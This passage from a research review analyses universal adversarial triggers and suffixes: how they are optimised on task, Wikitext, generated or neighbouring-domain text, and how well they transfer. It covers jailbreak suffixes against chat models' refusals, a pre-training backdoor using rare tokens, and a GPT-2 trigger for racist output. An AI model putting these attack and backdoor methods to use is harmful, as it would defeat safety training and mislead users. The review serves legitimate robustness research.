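Most of these triggers are gibberish, which makes them easy to spot. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, searched for more natural ones by running the optimisation through a text generator. The generator turns a vector of random noise $n$ into a phrase. The attackers put that phrase in front of a batch of texts, compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the noise, and take a step that increases the loss:

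$$n_{t+1}=\Pi\big[n_t+\eta\,\nabla_{n}L\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the vector back if it has moved too far from its starting point, because the generator would produce worse English at that distance. Song and colleagues ran 1,000 steps from each of 256 starting points. To choose the final trigger, they combined each candidate's effect on accuracy with its fluency, which they measured using GPT-2.

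The generator was trained on a separate corpus, the 1 Billion Word dataset. The search could therefore find only phrases the generator might produce, and it used the reviews to choose among them. One trigger, "combined energy efficiency", cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%. Raters judged 44% of the natural triggers to be natural text, compared with 23% of triggers found by the method of Wallace and colleagues and 83% of real text.

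Song and colleagues check for overfitting by reporting accuracy on both the development data used for the search and the test data. On film reviews, accuracy under their triggers differed by no more than 2.5 points between the two sets, and in five of six cases the trigger did slightly more damage on the test set. The development set contains only 872 reviews, and each search used just those with one label, so a few hundred reviews were evidently enough to find a trigger that works across the dataset.

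They also measured what the gradient contributes by comparing the attack with the best of 256 random word sequences. The table gives test accuracy with three-word triggers. The numbers differ from those above because Wallace and colleagues attacked different classifiers.

| Correct label | No trigger | Method of Wallace and colleagues | Natural trigger | Best of 256 random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
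| Positive review | 89.0% | 18.9% | 43.0% | 49.2% |
| Negative review | 82.6% | 9.1% | 20.0% | 32.8% |
| SNLI entailment | 89.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| SNLI neutral | 86.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 17.4% |
| SNLI contradiction | 79.8% | 47.2% | 54.6% | 61.5% |

For entailment, random search does almost as well as gradient search. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, report much the same for single words, although they scored the words only on development data. Their best randomly found word cut entailment accuracy from 91% to 0.2%. Even "spaghetti", which they picked by hand after trying at most two words, cut it to 20%. Almost any word unrelated to the premise seems to disturb the model's judgement that the hypothesis follows from it. The SNLI entailment figures are therefore poor evidence about how the choice of optimisation corpus affects an attack, because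 an attacker could find such a trigger using almost any text, or none. Film reviews and SNLI contradictions are more informative, since the gradient makes a clear difference there.

### From one set of film reviews to another

Song and colleagues also tested their triggers on a second classifier, which had the same architecture but was trained on film reviews from IMDB. It was about 90% accurate on both positive and negative reviews. Triggers optimised on the Stanford reviews cut its accuracy by 28.9 points on positive reviews and 18.1 points on negative ones. Triggers optimised on IMDB cut the Stanford classifier's accuracy by 33.7 and 30.1 points respectively.

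These drops are large but much smaller than those on the dataset used for the search. On the Stanford reviews, the natural triggers cut accuracy by 46 to 63 points for positive reviews and 63 to 74 points for negative ones, depending on trigger length. Song and colleagues don't give the length of the triggers they transferred, so the exact share of the effect that transferred is unknown, but it was less than a third for negative reviews.

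The cause of the 18-point drop is also unclear, because the IMDB test used both different reviews and a different classifier with its own weights. Trying the Stanford triggers on IMDB reviews with the original classifier would isolate the effect of the text. Trying them on Stanford reviews with a second classifier of the same design, trained on the same data, would show how much is lost when only the weights change. Without these tests, the drop could reflect a trigger that generalises well to new text but badly to new weights, or the reverse. The transfer test also lacks a random-phrase baseline, which can be strong, as the random sequences in the table above show.

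The change of domain is also very small. Both datasets consist of English film reviews with the same two labels, and a word like "soggy" is presumably negative in both. The result shows that the triggers don't depend entirely on quirks of the Stanford dataset, but it gives little idea of how well they would work on restaurant reviews, let alone on a task other than sentiment analysis.

### One suffix for five tasks

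More recent work attacks general-purpose language models, which can do many tasks without separate training for each. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) covers five tasks: sentiment (SST-2), inference (RTE), paraphrase detection (MRPC), yes/no questions (BoolQ) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA). The models, Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, are all small by current standards. Each classifies a text by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers.

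The study's own method needs no gradients from the attacked model. It keeps a probability distribution over tokens for each position in the suffix, samples suffixes from these distributions, and shifts probability towards tokens that appear in high-reward suffixes. The reward rises as the model assigns less probability to the right answer, corrected for the probability it assigns to that answer with no input. The study compares this method with *AutoPrompt* and the method of Wallace and colleagues, using four-token suffixes on Qwen2-1.5B. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy.

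| Task | Accuracy without suffix | Wallace and colleagues | *AutoPrompt* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89% | 7 points | 8 points | 14 points |
| RTE | 83% | 15 points | 3 points | 22 points |
| MRPC | 74% | 21 points | 4 points | 46 points |
| BoolQ | 70% | 8 points | 1 point | 11 points |
| PIQA | 65% | 16 points | 4 points | 4 points |

Reinforcement learning lowers accuracy most on four tasks. The method of Wallace and colleagues does best on PIQA, where it reduces accuracy to 49%, no better than guessing between two options. The average drop is 19.4 points for reinforcement learning and 13.4 for the method of Wallace and colleagues, but most of that gap comes from MRPC. Without MRPC, the averages are 12.8 and 11.5. On MRPC, reinforcement learning lowers accuracy by 46 points to 28%, well below guessing on a task with two possible answers, so the suffix probably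 pushes the model towards one particular answer rather than making it guess at random.

The ranking also depends on the measure. The study reports how far each suffix lowered the model's corrected confidence in the right answer, which is close to what the reinforcement learning was rewarded for. By that measure, both gradient methods beat reinforcement learning on SST-2 and BoolQ, but it comes first on PIQA. These figures are weak evidence that gradient-found triggers generalise worse across tasks. The study does not specify whether the gradient triggers were optimised on one task at a time or on a mixture, so the search method may not be the only difference.

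Results on the other two models are harder to interpret, because their accuracy without a suffix was often too low to fall much further. TinyLlama scored between 50% and 53% on every task except MRPC, and Phi-1.5 scored 50% on PIQA. These low scores are partly due to how the study poses the tasks. A companion paper on the same tasks and models, *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation* (Soor, Ghosh and Sur, 2025), found that TinyLlama's accuracy on SST-2 rose from 45% to 86% when the prompt included four worked examples.

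Both papers optimise a suffix on batches that mix examples from several tasks. The reinforcement-learning study then tests it on new examples of the same five tasks. This is harder than fooling one classifier, since a single suffix has to work on both film reviews and physical reasoning. But the design is still that of Wallace and colleagues, with a broader dataset, and it can't show whether a suffix would work on a task that was missing from the search. Leaving out each task in turn and testing the suffix on it would test this with little extra work. There is some reason to expect a suffix to work on unseen tasks when one model handles them all. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) attacked a commercial model of this kind without using gradients, and a suffix found on one dataset changed the model's answers for 90–100% of the documents in five others.

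## Attacks optimised on general text

Xu and colleagues designed the Wikitext attack introduced earlier, AToP (adversarial triggers on prompt-based learning), for an attacker who knows which public model a classifier was built from but not what the classifier does. The attacker has the pre-trained model's weights and some plain text, but never sees the fine-tuned classifier or its data. The aim is to find a small set of triggers that will work on whatever task the classifier performs.

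### Hiding words in Wikipedia articles

Without a task, the attacker has no labels from which to build a loss. Models such as RoBERTa, however, learn during pre-training to fill in hidden words, and any text can supply examples of that exercise. The attacker hides a word in a Wikitext passage, inserts the trigger near the gap, and checks how much probability the model still gives to the hidden word. The search minimises

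$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in D'}\log F(x',t)_y$$

Here $D'$ is the set of passages with a gap, $y$ is the hidden word, and $F(x',t)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$ when the passage $x'$ contains the trigger $t$. It doesn't matter which word the model predicts instead.

This loss weights the texts differently from the targeted loss described earlier. The derivative of $\log p_y$ with respect to the model's raw score for the hidden word is $1-p_y$, which is 0.05 when the word's probability is 95% and 0.99 when it has fallen to 1%. Passages on which the trigger already works therefore tend to have more influence on the next swap than those where the model still assigns the hidden word a high probability. The loss also has no lower limit, so the search can keep reducing it by making improbable words even less probable.

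The search otherwise resembles that of Wallace and colleagues, with a beam size of five. Each trigger gets one pass through 512 examples in batches of 16.

In a prompt-based classifier, the gap comes just before or just after the text, and Xu and colleagues arranged their Wikitext passages to match. They hid a word either in the first 10% of the passage, with the trigger after it, or in the last 10%, with the trigger before it. In both arrangements, zero to four words separated the hidden word from the trigger. They searched for all-purpose triggers on a mixture of both arrangements and for position-specific triggers on one at a time. So the attack uses some knowledge of how people write prompts, even though it needs no task data.

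A trigger can score well on this loss without changing any labels. Suppose a film-review classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.30 and "bad" a probability of 0.10. One trigger lowers these to 0.03 and 0.01, and the classifier still predicts "good". Another changes them to 0.03 and 0.05, and the prediction switches to "bad". Both triggers cut the probability of the right word tenfold, so they would score equally well. Xu and colleagues hypothesised that triggers which mislead the pre-trained model would also mislead classifiers built on it, and then tested this.

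### Results on six tasks

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on six tasks, using four templates for each. Two contain a few words of guidance, such as "It was ___" for film reviews, and the other two just put the gap next to the text. The table shows results for five-token triggers. The "optimised" column is for the position-specific set, which had the highest average, and the ± figures give the spread across templates. The last two columns average this set with the all-purpose one. As before, an attack succeeds if any of three triggers changes a correct prediction.

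| Task | Accuracy, no trigger | Random words | Optimised | Template with wording | Template without wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9% | 17.7% | 36.0% (±21.2) | 15.2% | 70.1% |
| Fake news | 76.8% | 12.8% | 61.8% (±23.9) | 60.9% | 65.4% |
| Hate speech | 81.8% | 29.2% | 51.1% (±17.4) | 39.4% | 56.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.7% | 8.1% | 43.7% (±7.4) | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| SST film reviews | 85.5% | 33.0% | 62.6% (±21.6) | 36.1% | 84.3% |
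| AG News topics | 87.1% | 5.6% | 43.9% (±38.3) | 7.6% | 60.5% |
| Average | 83.8% | 17.7% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 65.4% |

On average, the optimised triggers succeed 2.8 times as often as random words. The average success rate for a single trigger is between about 17%, if no two triggers in a set ever worked on the same text, and 49.9%, if all three always worked on the same texts.

Having several triggers may help because a trigger that makes every news item look real can't change the label of an item that the classifier already considers real. Changing that label takes a second trigger that pushes towards "fake". Xu and colleagues give a similar reason for using several triggers in another attack in the same paper.

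Xu and colleagues report that the attack succeeds more often on every task when the template has no wording, and twice as often on average. For news topics, it succeeds on 60.5% of texts when the template has no wording and 7.6% when it does, which is barely above the 5.6% that random words achieve across all four templates. Perhaps a phrase like "It was ___" helps the model predict what kind of word belongs in the gap, while without one the model has only a few fine-tuning examples to go by. A developer whose template includes wording would face a much weaker attack than the 49.9% average suggests.

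Wikitext triggers may also work better on some kinds of text than on others, though the evidence is weak. The short SST film reviews have the highest raw success rate, but random words also succeed unusually often on them. After subtracting the random-word rate, the two news tasks show the largest gains, at 49 points for fake news and 38 for news topics, compared with 22 for tweets (the hate-speech task) and 18 for fake reviews. News is arguably closer to encyclopaedia prose than tweets or product reviews are, so similarity between the texts could explain this ordering. But the tasks also differ in text length, number of labels and number of training examples, and results vary so much across templates that the ordering could easily be due to chance.

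Arranging the search texts to match the template helps mainly with short triggers. With three tokens, position-specific triggers averaged 36.0% and all-purpose ones 29.3%, compared with 12.4% for random words. With five tokens, the all-purpose set reached 48.4%, almost the same as the position-specific set.

### Why prompt-based classifiers inherit the weakness

Xu and colleagues attribute these results to how little prompt-based learning changes the model. Pre-training teaches the model to fill gaps in text, and a prompt-based classifier also fills gaps, so it needs little fine-tuning and a trigger that disrupts gap-filling still works. Conventional fine-tuning adds a new output layer to the model. This layer reads the model's vector for a special marker added to the text, and pre-training has not prepared that vector for the new task.

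To test conventional fine-tuned classifiers, Xu and colleagues adapted the attack to search for triggers that move the marker's vector as far as possible from its position without a trigger. Five-token triggers succeeded on an average of 9.3% of texts across the same six tasks, compared with 7.0% for random words. Three-token triggers did slightly worse than random words, at 4.0% compared with 4.8%. Xu and colleagues plotted the vectors and found that fine-tuning had moved them drastically, but the trigger had hardly moved them. In the prompt-based classifiers, the trigger usually moved the vector at the gap by a large amount.

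Conventionally fine-tuned classifiers are vulnerable to triggers. Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues both successfully attacked classifiers of this general kind, using task data and the finished classifier's gradients. The AToP attacker has neither. The adapted loss also rewards only distance, and a vector can move a long way without crossing the boundary between two labels, which doesn't exist until someone fine-tunes the model. The failure may therefore have more to do with the loss than with Wikitext. Searching for triggers on Wikitext passages with the finished classifier's gradient, then trying them on the task, could test this.

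Xu and colleagues' explanation also fits the earlier finding that more fine-tuning examples weaken AToP, because more training should take the classifier further from the pre-trained model. They also tested a backdoor attack, in which the attacker tampers with the pre-trained model before others download it. They continued RoBERTa's pre-training on 30,000 Wikitext sentences, some containing rare tokens such as "cf", and taught the model to produce a fixed vector at the gap whenever one of these tokens appeared. The backdoor succeeded on 99.5% of texts on average, and its success rate did not fall much even with 128 fine-tuning examples per class. It may have withstood fine-tuning because it moved the vector at the gap further than AToP's triggers did.

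Evidence from attacks that don't use triggers also supports the view that prompt-based classifiers are unusually fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023) compares models' accuracy on ordinary test data and on a benchmark of adversarially altered texts. The basic form of prompt-based fine-tuning lost a larger share of its accuracy than conventional fine-tuning did, whether the conventional model was trained on the full data or only a few examples.

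Similarity to pre-training explains the effect of template wording less well. Templates with wording are harder to attack than those without, even though a gap inside "It was ___" looks more like pre-training text than a gap placed directly beside a review. Similarity alone would make templates with wording easier to attack.

### Adding a fluency term

AToP's triggers are fairly easy to remove because they look odd. Some, such as "Email Cancel Send", read like fragments of web pages. Xu and colleagues tried a filter that deletes a word if removing it makes the rest of the text more probable under GPT-2. The filter cut the success rate of the position-specific five-token set from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. It also deletes some legitimate words, which lowered the classifiers' ordinary accuracy by 2.5 and 5.0 points respectively.

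Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, tried to make the triggers more natural (the first authors of the two papers are different people). They kept AToP's attack loss and added a term that rewards each token for being predictable from the tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(t),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(t)=-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{L}F(t_i\mid t_{1:i-1})$$

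$L$ is the length of the trigger and $\alpha$ is the weight on fluency. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. The fluency term depends only on the trigger's own wording, since one fixed phrase can't fit the meaning of every text it might appear in. The term is a negated average of probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 0. With $\alpha=0.01$, it can change the total by at most 0.01, so it affects the choice only between triggers that are almost equally effective.

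The rest of the set-up follows AToP closely. It uses the same model and six tasks, with 512 examples per trigger, this time from the WikiText-2 version of Wikitext. Xu and Wang report that with the best choice of $\alpha$, five-token triggers succeed on more than 70% of texts in every dataset and on close to 100% in AG News, SST and IMDB. On each dataset, at least one value of $\alpha$ beats AToP, which corresponds to $\alpha=0$.

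Choosing the best $\alpha$ separately for each dataset inflates these figures. If $\alpha$ made no difference and chance alone ranked five non-zero values and the AToP baseline, at least one of the five would beat the baseline on a given dataset five times out of six, and on all six datasets about one time in three. An attacker without task data also has no obvious way to choose the best $\alpha$. The success rates aren't directly comparable with AToP's 49.9% either, because Xu and Wang define success for a single trigger and do not average over values of $\alpha$.

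The two studies also disagree about templates. Xu and Wang found large differences between templates with and without wording on four datasets. They found no large difference on fake reviews, where Xu and colleagues had found one of the largest. This may be partly because Xu and Wang always put the text before the gap, while Xu and colleagues averaged over both orders.

Xu and Wang showed ChatGPT two versions of 300 texts from each of four datasets, one with an AToP trigger and one with a LinkPrompt trigger, and asked which was more natural. ChatGPT preferred LinkPrompt in 74% to 93% of cases with five-token triggers and in 52% to 90% with three-token triggers, though 52% could easily be due to chance. The AToP version always came first in the question, so any tendency to choose the second option would have inflated LinkPrompt's score.

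The triggers are still far from natural English. One is "Related Articles Sega Console Controller", and Xu and Wang acknowledge that people find their triggers unnatural.

Their filtering experiment gives the clearest evidence of the trade-off between fluency and attack success. The table shows success rates before and after applying a filter similar to Xu and colleagues'. The rates before filtering were calculated by adding the reported drop to the rate after filtering. The LinkPrompt figures are averages of a more effective and a less effective group of triggers.

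| Task and trigger length | AToP, before | AToP, after | LinkPrompt, before | LinkPrompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 tokens | 52.2% | 27.8% | 41.2% | 28.7% |
| SST, 5 tokens | 62.6% | 41.6% | 75.4% | 54.8% |
| SST, 7 tokens | 87.9% | 39.2% | 62.6% | 63.1% |
| Hate speech, 3 tokens | 79.1% | 50.1% | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| Hate speech, 5 tokens | 57.2% | 45.6% | 55.4% | 48.3% |
| Hate speech, 7 tokens | 74.7% | 43.0% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

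Without a filter, AToP does better in five of the six rows, and its average success rate is 69%, compared with 59% for LinkPrompt. When a defender filters for out-of-place words, LinkPrompt has a modest advantage. It does better in five of the six rows and averages 47%, compared with 41% for AToP.

Some of the attacks' success after filtering probably comes from the filter itself. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.8 points on SST and 15.9 on hate speech, several times the drop caused by the filter that Xu and colleagues used. In the less effective LinkPrompt group, success rose after filtering in five of six cases, most likely because the filter deleted useful words from the texts and left much of the trigger in place.

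Fluency constraints can weaken an attack less than they did in LinkPrompt. Arockiaraj and colleagues, who searched on film reviews, combined a penalty for improbable wording with a filter that allows only common patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb-adjective-noun. Their attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on negative reviews to 12.1% with these constraints and to 9.3% without them. They searched on the task's own data, but their model and fluency penalty also differed from LinkPrompt's, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the choice of text.

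### No comparison between general corpora

AToP and LinkPrompt both search only on Wikitext. They show that general text can be enough to attack a prompt-based classifier, but not whether Wikitext works better or worse than news, novels or forum posts. No published study appears to have repeated the search on a second general corpus with the same model and method. Neither paper ran its search on the tasks' own data, so it is also unknown how much that data would strengthen the attack.

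The corpus could matter for two reasons. AToP hides words near the beginning or end of a passage, and the words there probably differ between an encyclopaedia article and a tweet or product review. The model's familiarity with the text could also matter. If a passage appeared many times in pre-training and the model is nearly certain of the hidden word, the $1-p_y$ factor makes the passage contribute little to the gradient. An unfamiliar corpus might therefore produce larger gradients, though it might also steer the search towards words that the model would never predict.

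However, many of the triggers contain pieces of web pages that are not typical of Wikipedia articles. This may be because the triggers depend more on what the model learnt in pre-training than on the 512 passages used to find them. If so, another corpus might lead to much the same triggers.

Comparing corpora would take many searches, because the result of any single search depends partly on luck. Suppose that success rates for one template and task vary between random starts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Detecting a ten-point difference between two corpora, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, would then take about 35 searches on each. Xu and Wang needed around an hour on one A100 graphics processor to find a five-token trigger, so the searches would take about 70 hours. Detecting a five-point difference would take four times as long.

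## Selecting, generating or reducing the optimisation text

An attacker who can't get task data can instead use Wikitext, text generated by the attacked model, a handful of handwritten sentences, or data from a neighbouring domain. Experiments with these substitutes give some idea of what texts a search needs.

### Text generated from the model itself

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, got their optimisation corpus out of the classifier they were attacking. Their method runs the HotFlip rule twice. The first search starts from a row of identical words ("the the the") and replaces them so that the classifier becomes as confident as possible in a class $c$:

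$$\hat{x}_c=\underset{x}{\arg\min}\;L(c,f(x))$$

They call the result a class impression. One impression of a positive film review begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". Different starting words and lengths give different impressions. The second search is the usual search for a universal trigger, but it uses the impressions instead of real texts.

The attacker needs the model's gradients but no data. For film reviews (SST), Singla and colleagues used 300 generated samples, while the method of Wallace and colleagues used 900 real reviews. For SNLI, the figures were 400 generated samples and 9,000 real sentence pairs. But 900 and 9,000 are the sizes of the validation sets, not the minimum that a search needs, and Song and colleagues found effective triggers with a few hundred reviews. Each generated sample also requires its own search, so the smaller counts don't make generated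 text more efficient.

The table compares accuracy under triggers from the two kinds of text. The film-review triggers have three words and the SNLI triggers have one. The figures are averages over the three best triggers of each kind against the ESIM model.

| Correct label | No trigger | Trigger from real data | Trigger from impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
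| Negative review | 80.3% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| SNLI entailment | 91% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| SNLI neutral | 88% | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| SNLI contradiction | 79% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

The match is very close, but most of the rows are weak evidence. Earlier experiments showed that almost any unrelated word breaks entailment, and neither kind of trigger has much effect on contradiction. For positive reviews, the two triggers are "worthless endurance useless" and "useless endurance useless". Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, as Wallace and colleagues had done, but "useless" evidently remained. A search on almost any text would probably find that "useless" makes a review look negative. The neutral pairs are the most informative row, and the generated text did slightly better on them.

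Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the SNLI impressions are generally far from the training data. One premise, for example, begins "zucchini restrooms swimming golds". So the optimisation text for this kind of trigger doesn't have to resemble the text under attack.

Another of their experiments suggests why. They took the opening words of the contradiction impressions, kept those that worked best against the neutral impressions, and put each one in front of real neutral hypotheses. "Snakes" cut accuracy from 88% to 9%, while the best trigger from either full search lowered it only to 12%. The model has absorbed SNLI's word biases, and an attacker can recover them from its weights, so even a data-free attack uses information from the training set.

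Paraphrase detection should depend less on single words, because the model has to compare two sentences. Triggers from impressions lowered accuracy on this task from 95% to 45% for one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other. These drops of 50 and 19 points are well short of the "more than 70%" stated in the paper's text for both classes. Singla and colleagues report no triggers from real data for this task, so the smaller effect could come from the generated text or from the task.

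### Target text and input text

A classifier's target is a label, so the attacker only has inputs to choose. When Wallace and colleagues attacked the text generator GPT-2, they also had to choose target text. They wanted a trigger that would make GPT-2 produce racist text whatever the user had typed, and they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{Y},\,x\sim\mathcal{T}}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\big(1-p(y_i\mid s,x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big)$$

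where $\mathcal{Y}$ stands for all racist outputs and $\mathcal{T}$ for all user inputs. At first they used racist tweets as targets and other tweets as inputs. Later they replaced the target tweets with thirty handwritten statements, averaging ten tokens or so, and left out the user inputs altogether. They report that this gave similar results, without attaching figures to the claim.

If so, about 300 tokens of target text worked as well as two collections of tweets. The form of the loss may partly explain this. The derivative of $\log(1-p)$ with respect to the model's raw score for the target word is $-p$, so a target word with a probability of 50% gets fifty times the weight of one with a probability of 1%, whereas the usual classification loss gives more weight to less probable target words. A few sentences whose words GPT-2 already predicts with fairly high probability could therefore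 dominate the gradient even in a large corpus, and the rest of the tweets would add little.

The inputs may have been unnecessary because the goal was so loose. Any racist continuation counted, so the trigger only had to establish a kind of content that would persist after an unrelated user input. A sentiment trigger has a harder task because it must outweigh the review's content, and the search needs reviews to measure whether it does. The question-answering attack is in between, since it targeted a particular phrase but the "why" trigger also worked with a different phrase.

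This suggests that target text matters more when the output is open-ended and the attacker wants a certain kind of content, while input text matters more when the trigger has to override evidence in the input. The GPT-2 result supports this only modestly, because Wallace and colleagues changed both texts at once. Their thirty purpose-written sentences may be better targets than tweets, and that improvement could have hidden a loss from dropping the inputs. Testing each set of targets with each choice of inputs would separate the two effects.

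### Text from a neighbouring domain

Datta (*Learn2Weight*, 2022) considered an attacker who knows what a classifier does but has neither its weights nor its data. The attacker collects text from a similar domain, trains a substitute classifier on it, and uses the substitute's gradients to alter texts that the substitute classifies correctly. The attacker then gives the altered texts to the real classifier. The method edits each text separately, so it is a weaker test than a universal trigger would be.

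The experiments use Amazon product reviews, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews per category. In one example, the attack changed "a clever, insightful, and wicked film" in a DVD review to "a sane, thoughtful, and wicked flick". This changed the prediction of a classifier trained on baby product reviews from positive to negative.

The table shows the target classifier's accuracy on reviews from each attack domain before and after the reviews were altered. Datta's tables are inconsistent about which attack domain produced which result. The rows here use the only assignment that matches the paper's text and gives each pair of domains the same vocabulary overlap in both directions.

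| Target domain | Attack domain | Vocabulary overlap | Unaltered reviews | Altered reviews | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Books | – | 88.0% | 52.5% | 35.5 |
| Books | DVDs | 0.455 | 74.5% | 39.5% | 35.0 |
| Books | Magazines | 0.381 | 72.6% | 39.8% | 32.8 |
| Books | Baby products | 0.255 | 64.6% | 42.1% | 22.5 |
| Magazines | Magazines | – | 96.0% | 57.0% | 39.0 |
| Magazines | Books | 0.381 | 67.3% | 34.3% | 33.0 |
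| Magazines | DVDs | 0.345 | 66.3% | 36.6% | 29.7 |
| Magazines | Baby products | 0.260 | 73.9% | 38.1% | 35.8 |
| Baby products | Baby products | – | 89.0% | 63.2% | 25.8 |
| Baby products | DVDs | 0.270 | 62.4% | 36.5% | 25.9 |
| Baby products | Magazines | 0.260 | 66.5% | 40.1% | 26.4 |
| Baby products | Books | 0.255 | 65.2% | 38.6% | 26.6 |

Accuracy after the attack is lower on reviews from other domains than on reviews from the target's own, because the classifier already gets many reviews from other domains wrong before they are altered. The alterations themselves lower its accuracy by an average of 30 points on other domains and 33 on its own. These drops are approximate, because accuracy on unaltered text was measured on all the test reviews, while the attack uses only those that the substitute got right. Even so, an attacker who only has reviews from another domain seems to lose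 rather little.

Datta concludes that the attack gets stronger as the two domains become more similar, but the evidence is thin. For a given target, accuracy after the attack varies by only three or four points across the three attack domains. If each test set contained 400 reviews, the standard error of each accuracy would be about 2.4 points. The drops in accuracy also don't consistently follow vocabulary overlap. The baby-product reviews reduced the magazine classifier's accuracy the most, despite sharing the least vocabulary with the magazine reviews. Datta's other measure of similarity, transfer loss, is meant to be the increase in a classifier's error when it is applied to the other domain. For books and DVDs, the accuracies imply an increase of 13.5 points, but Datta reports zero.

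An attacker could also filter individual texts, keeping those that resemble the target's data. Datta includes this step in an illustration in which a physician rewrites a patient's history to get it past an insurer's opioid-risk model. In the reported experiments, Datta only chooses between whole domains, so whether filtering would help is untested.

### Similar prompts and varied prompts

A 2024 study of attacks on chat models' refusals reported that suffixes became less universal when the prompts used to optimise them were semantically similar. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this, because suffixes in its experiments transferred slightly better between similar prompts.

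One study ran greedy coordinate gradient 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four fairly small chat models. It then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, making 990,000 trials per model. A logistic regression estimated how the odds of success changed with the similarity between the request a suffix was optimised for and the request it was tried on, allowing for differences in how easy the requests were to attack and how strong the suffixes were.

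Similarity had a positive but mostly small effect on all four models. When Ball and colleagues measured similarity using the attacked model's own internal activations, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by 1.06 on Vicuna and 1.92 on Qwen, with the two Llama models in between. A suffix that would otherwise succeed 10% of the time would succeed 10.5% of the time on Vicuna and 17.6% on Qwen. When a separate model measured similarity, the multipliers ranged from 1.04 to 1.25. Similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in outcomes, while adding the identities of the request and the suffix brought the total to between 61% and 79%. Some suffixes failed on the request used to find them but worked on others.

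How far a suffix moved a request's activations away from refusal was a better predictor of success. Ball and colleagues measured this movement along a "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Each additional standard deviation of movement multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. The measure is partly a description of success, though, because they took it from the same pair of request and suffix whose outcome they were predicting. There is some evidence that the movement also causes success. When they changed the search to reward it, the share of successful pairs on one model rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% at the two strongest settings.

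The two findings about similarity are compatible because they concern different distances. Ball and colleagues optimised each suffix on a single prompt and measured how close that prompt was to the test prompt. The 2024 finding is about how close the training prompts are to each other. If suffixes work a little better on prompts close to the one they were trained on, a varied training set should help, because more test prompts will be close to a training prompt. But the effect Ball and colleagues measured is too small for this to explain much.

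Averaging may be more important. Suppose that the gradient on each prompt has a part common to all prompts and a part specific to that prompt, and that the specific parts of any two training prompts have a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging over $n$ prompts then reduces the specific part only as much as averaging over

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

unrelated prompts would. With 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 6.9. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.9, so the search would be little better protected against prompt-specific tokens than if it had used two unrelated prompts. An attacker who can use many triggers may prefer similar texts for that very reason, as in the retrieval attacks that group queries by k-means.

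Ball and colleagues do not test this, because each of their training sets contains only one prompt and so cannot vary in diversity. A direct test would compare training sets of the same size that differ in how similar their prompts are to each other, using test prompts that are equally far from all the sets.

### Overfitting to the source prompt

Optimising on a single prompt makes overfitting especially likely. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training chat models to resist suffixes found on other models, provides some evidence on this. In a side experiment, the researchers tried 15 suffixes, each optimised for one prompt, on 29 other prompts with the undefended Mistral-7B. The suffixes succeeded 51.3% of the time.

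Surprisingly, suffixes that finished their own searches with a higher loss transferred better. Those with a final loss of at least 1.5 succeeded on 71.3% of the new prompts, compared with 46.3% for the rest. Wertheizer and colleagues hypothesise that heavily optimised suffixes overfit to the tokens of the source prompt, while less optimised ones exploit a broader weakness.

The averages imply that only three of the 15 suffixes were in the high-loss group. One of them succeeded on 27 of the 29 prompts (93.1%), so the other two must have averaged about 60%. That is still above 46.3%, but two suffixes are too few to establish a trend. The paper's main text describes transfer as varying little with the loss.

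A long search can also end with a high loss. The 15 suffixes came from five source models, and some models are much harder to attack than others, so the same number of steps can end at very different losses. The high-loss suffixes may have transferred well because of the models they came from, or because attacking a resistant model requires a stronger suffix.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested the length of the search separately, using suffixes from 10 source prompts on 8 new ones. Transfer was 30% after 10 steps and 36% after 500. This difference is well within chance for about 80 pairs of prompts, so longer searches helped slightly, if at all. The result fits the idea that most of what transfers appears early, but it doesn't suggest that later steps do harm. The search may also account for only part of the 30%, because Mistral-7B is easy to attack and might have answered some of these requests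 with a random suffix or none.

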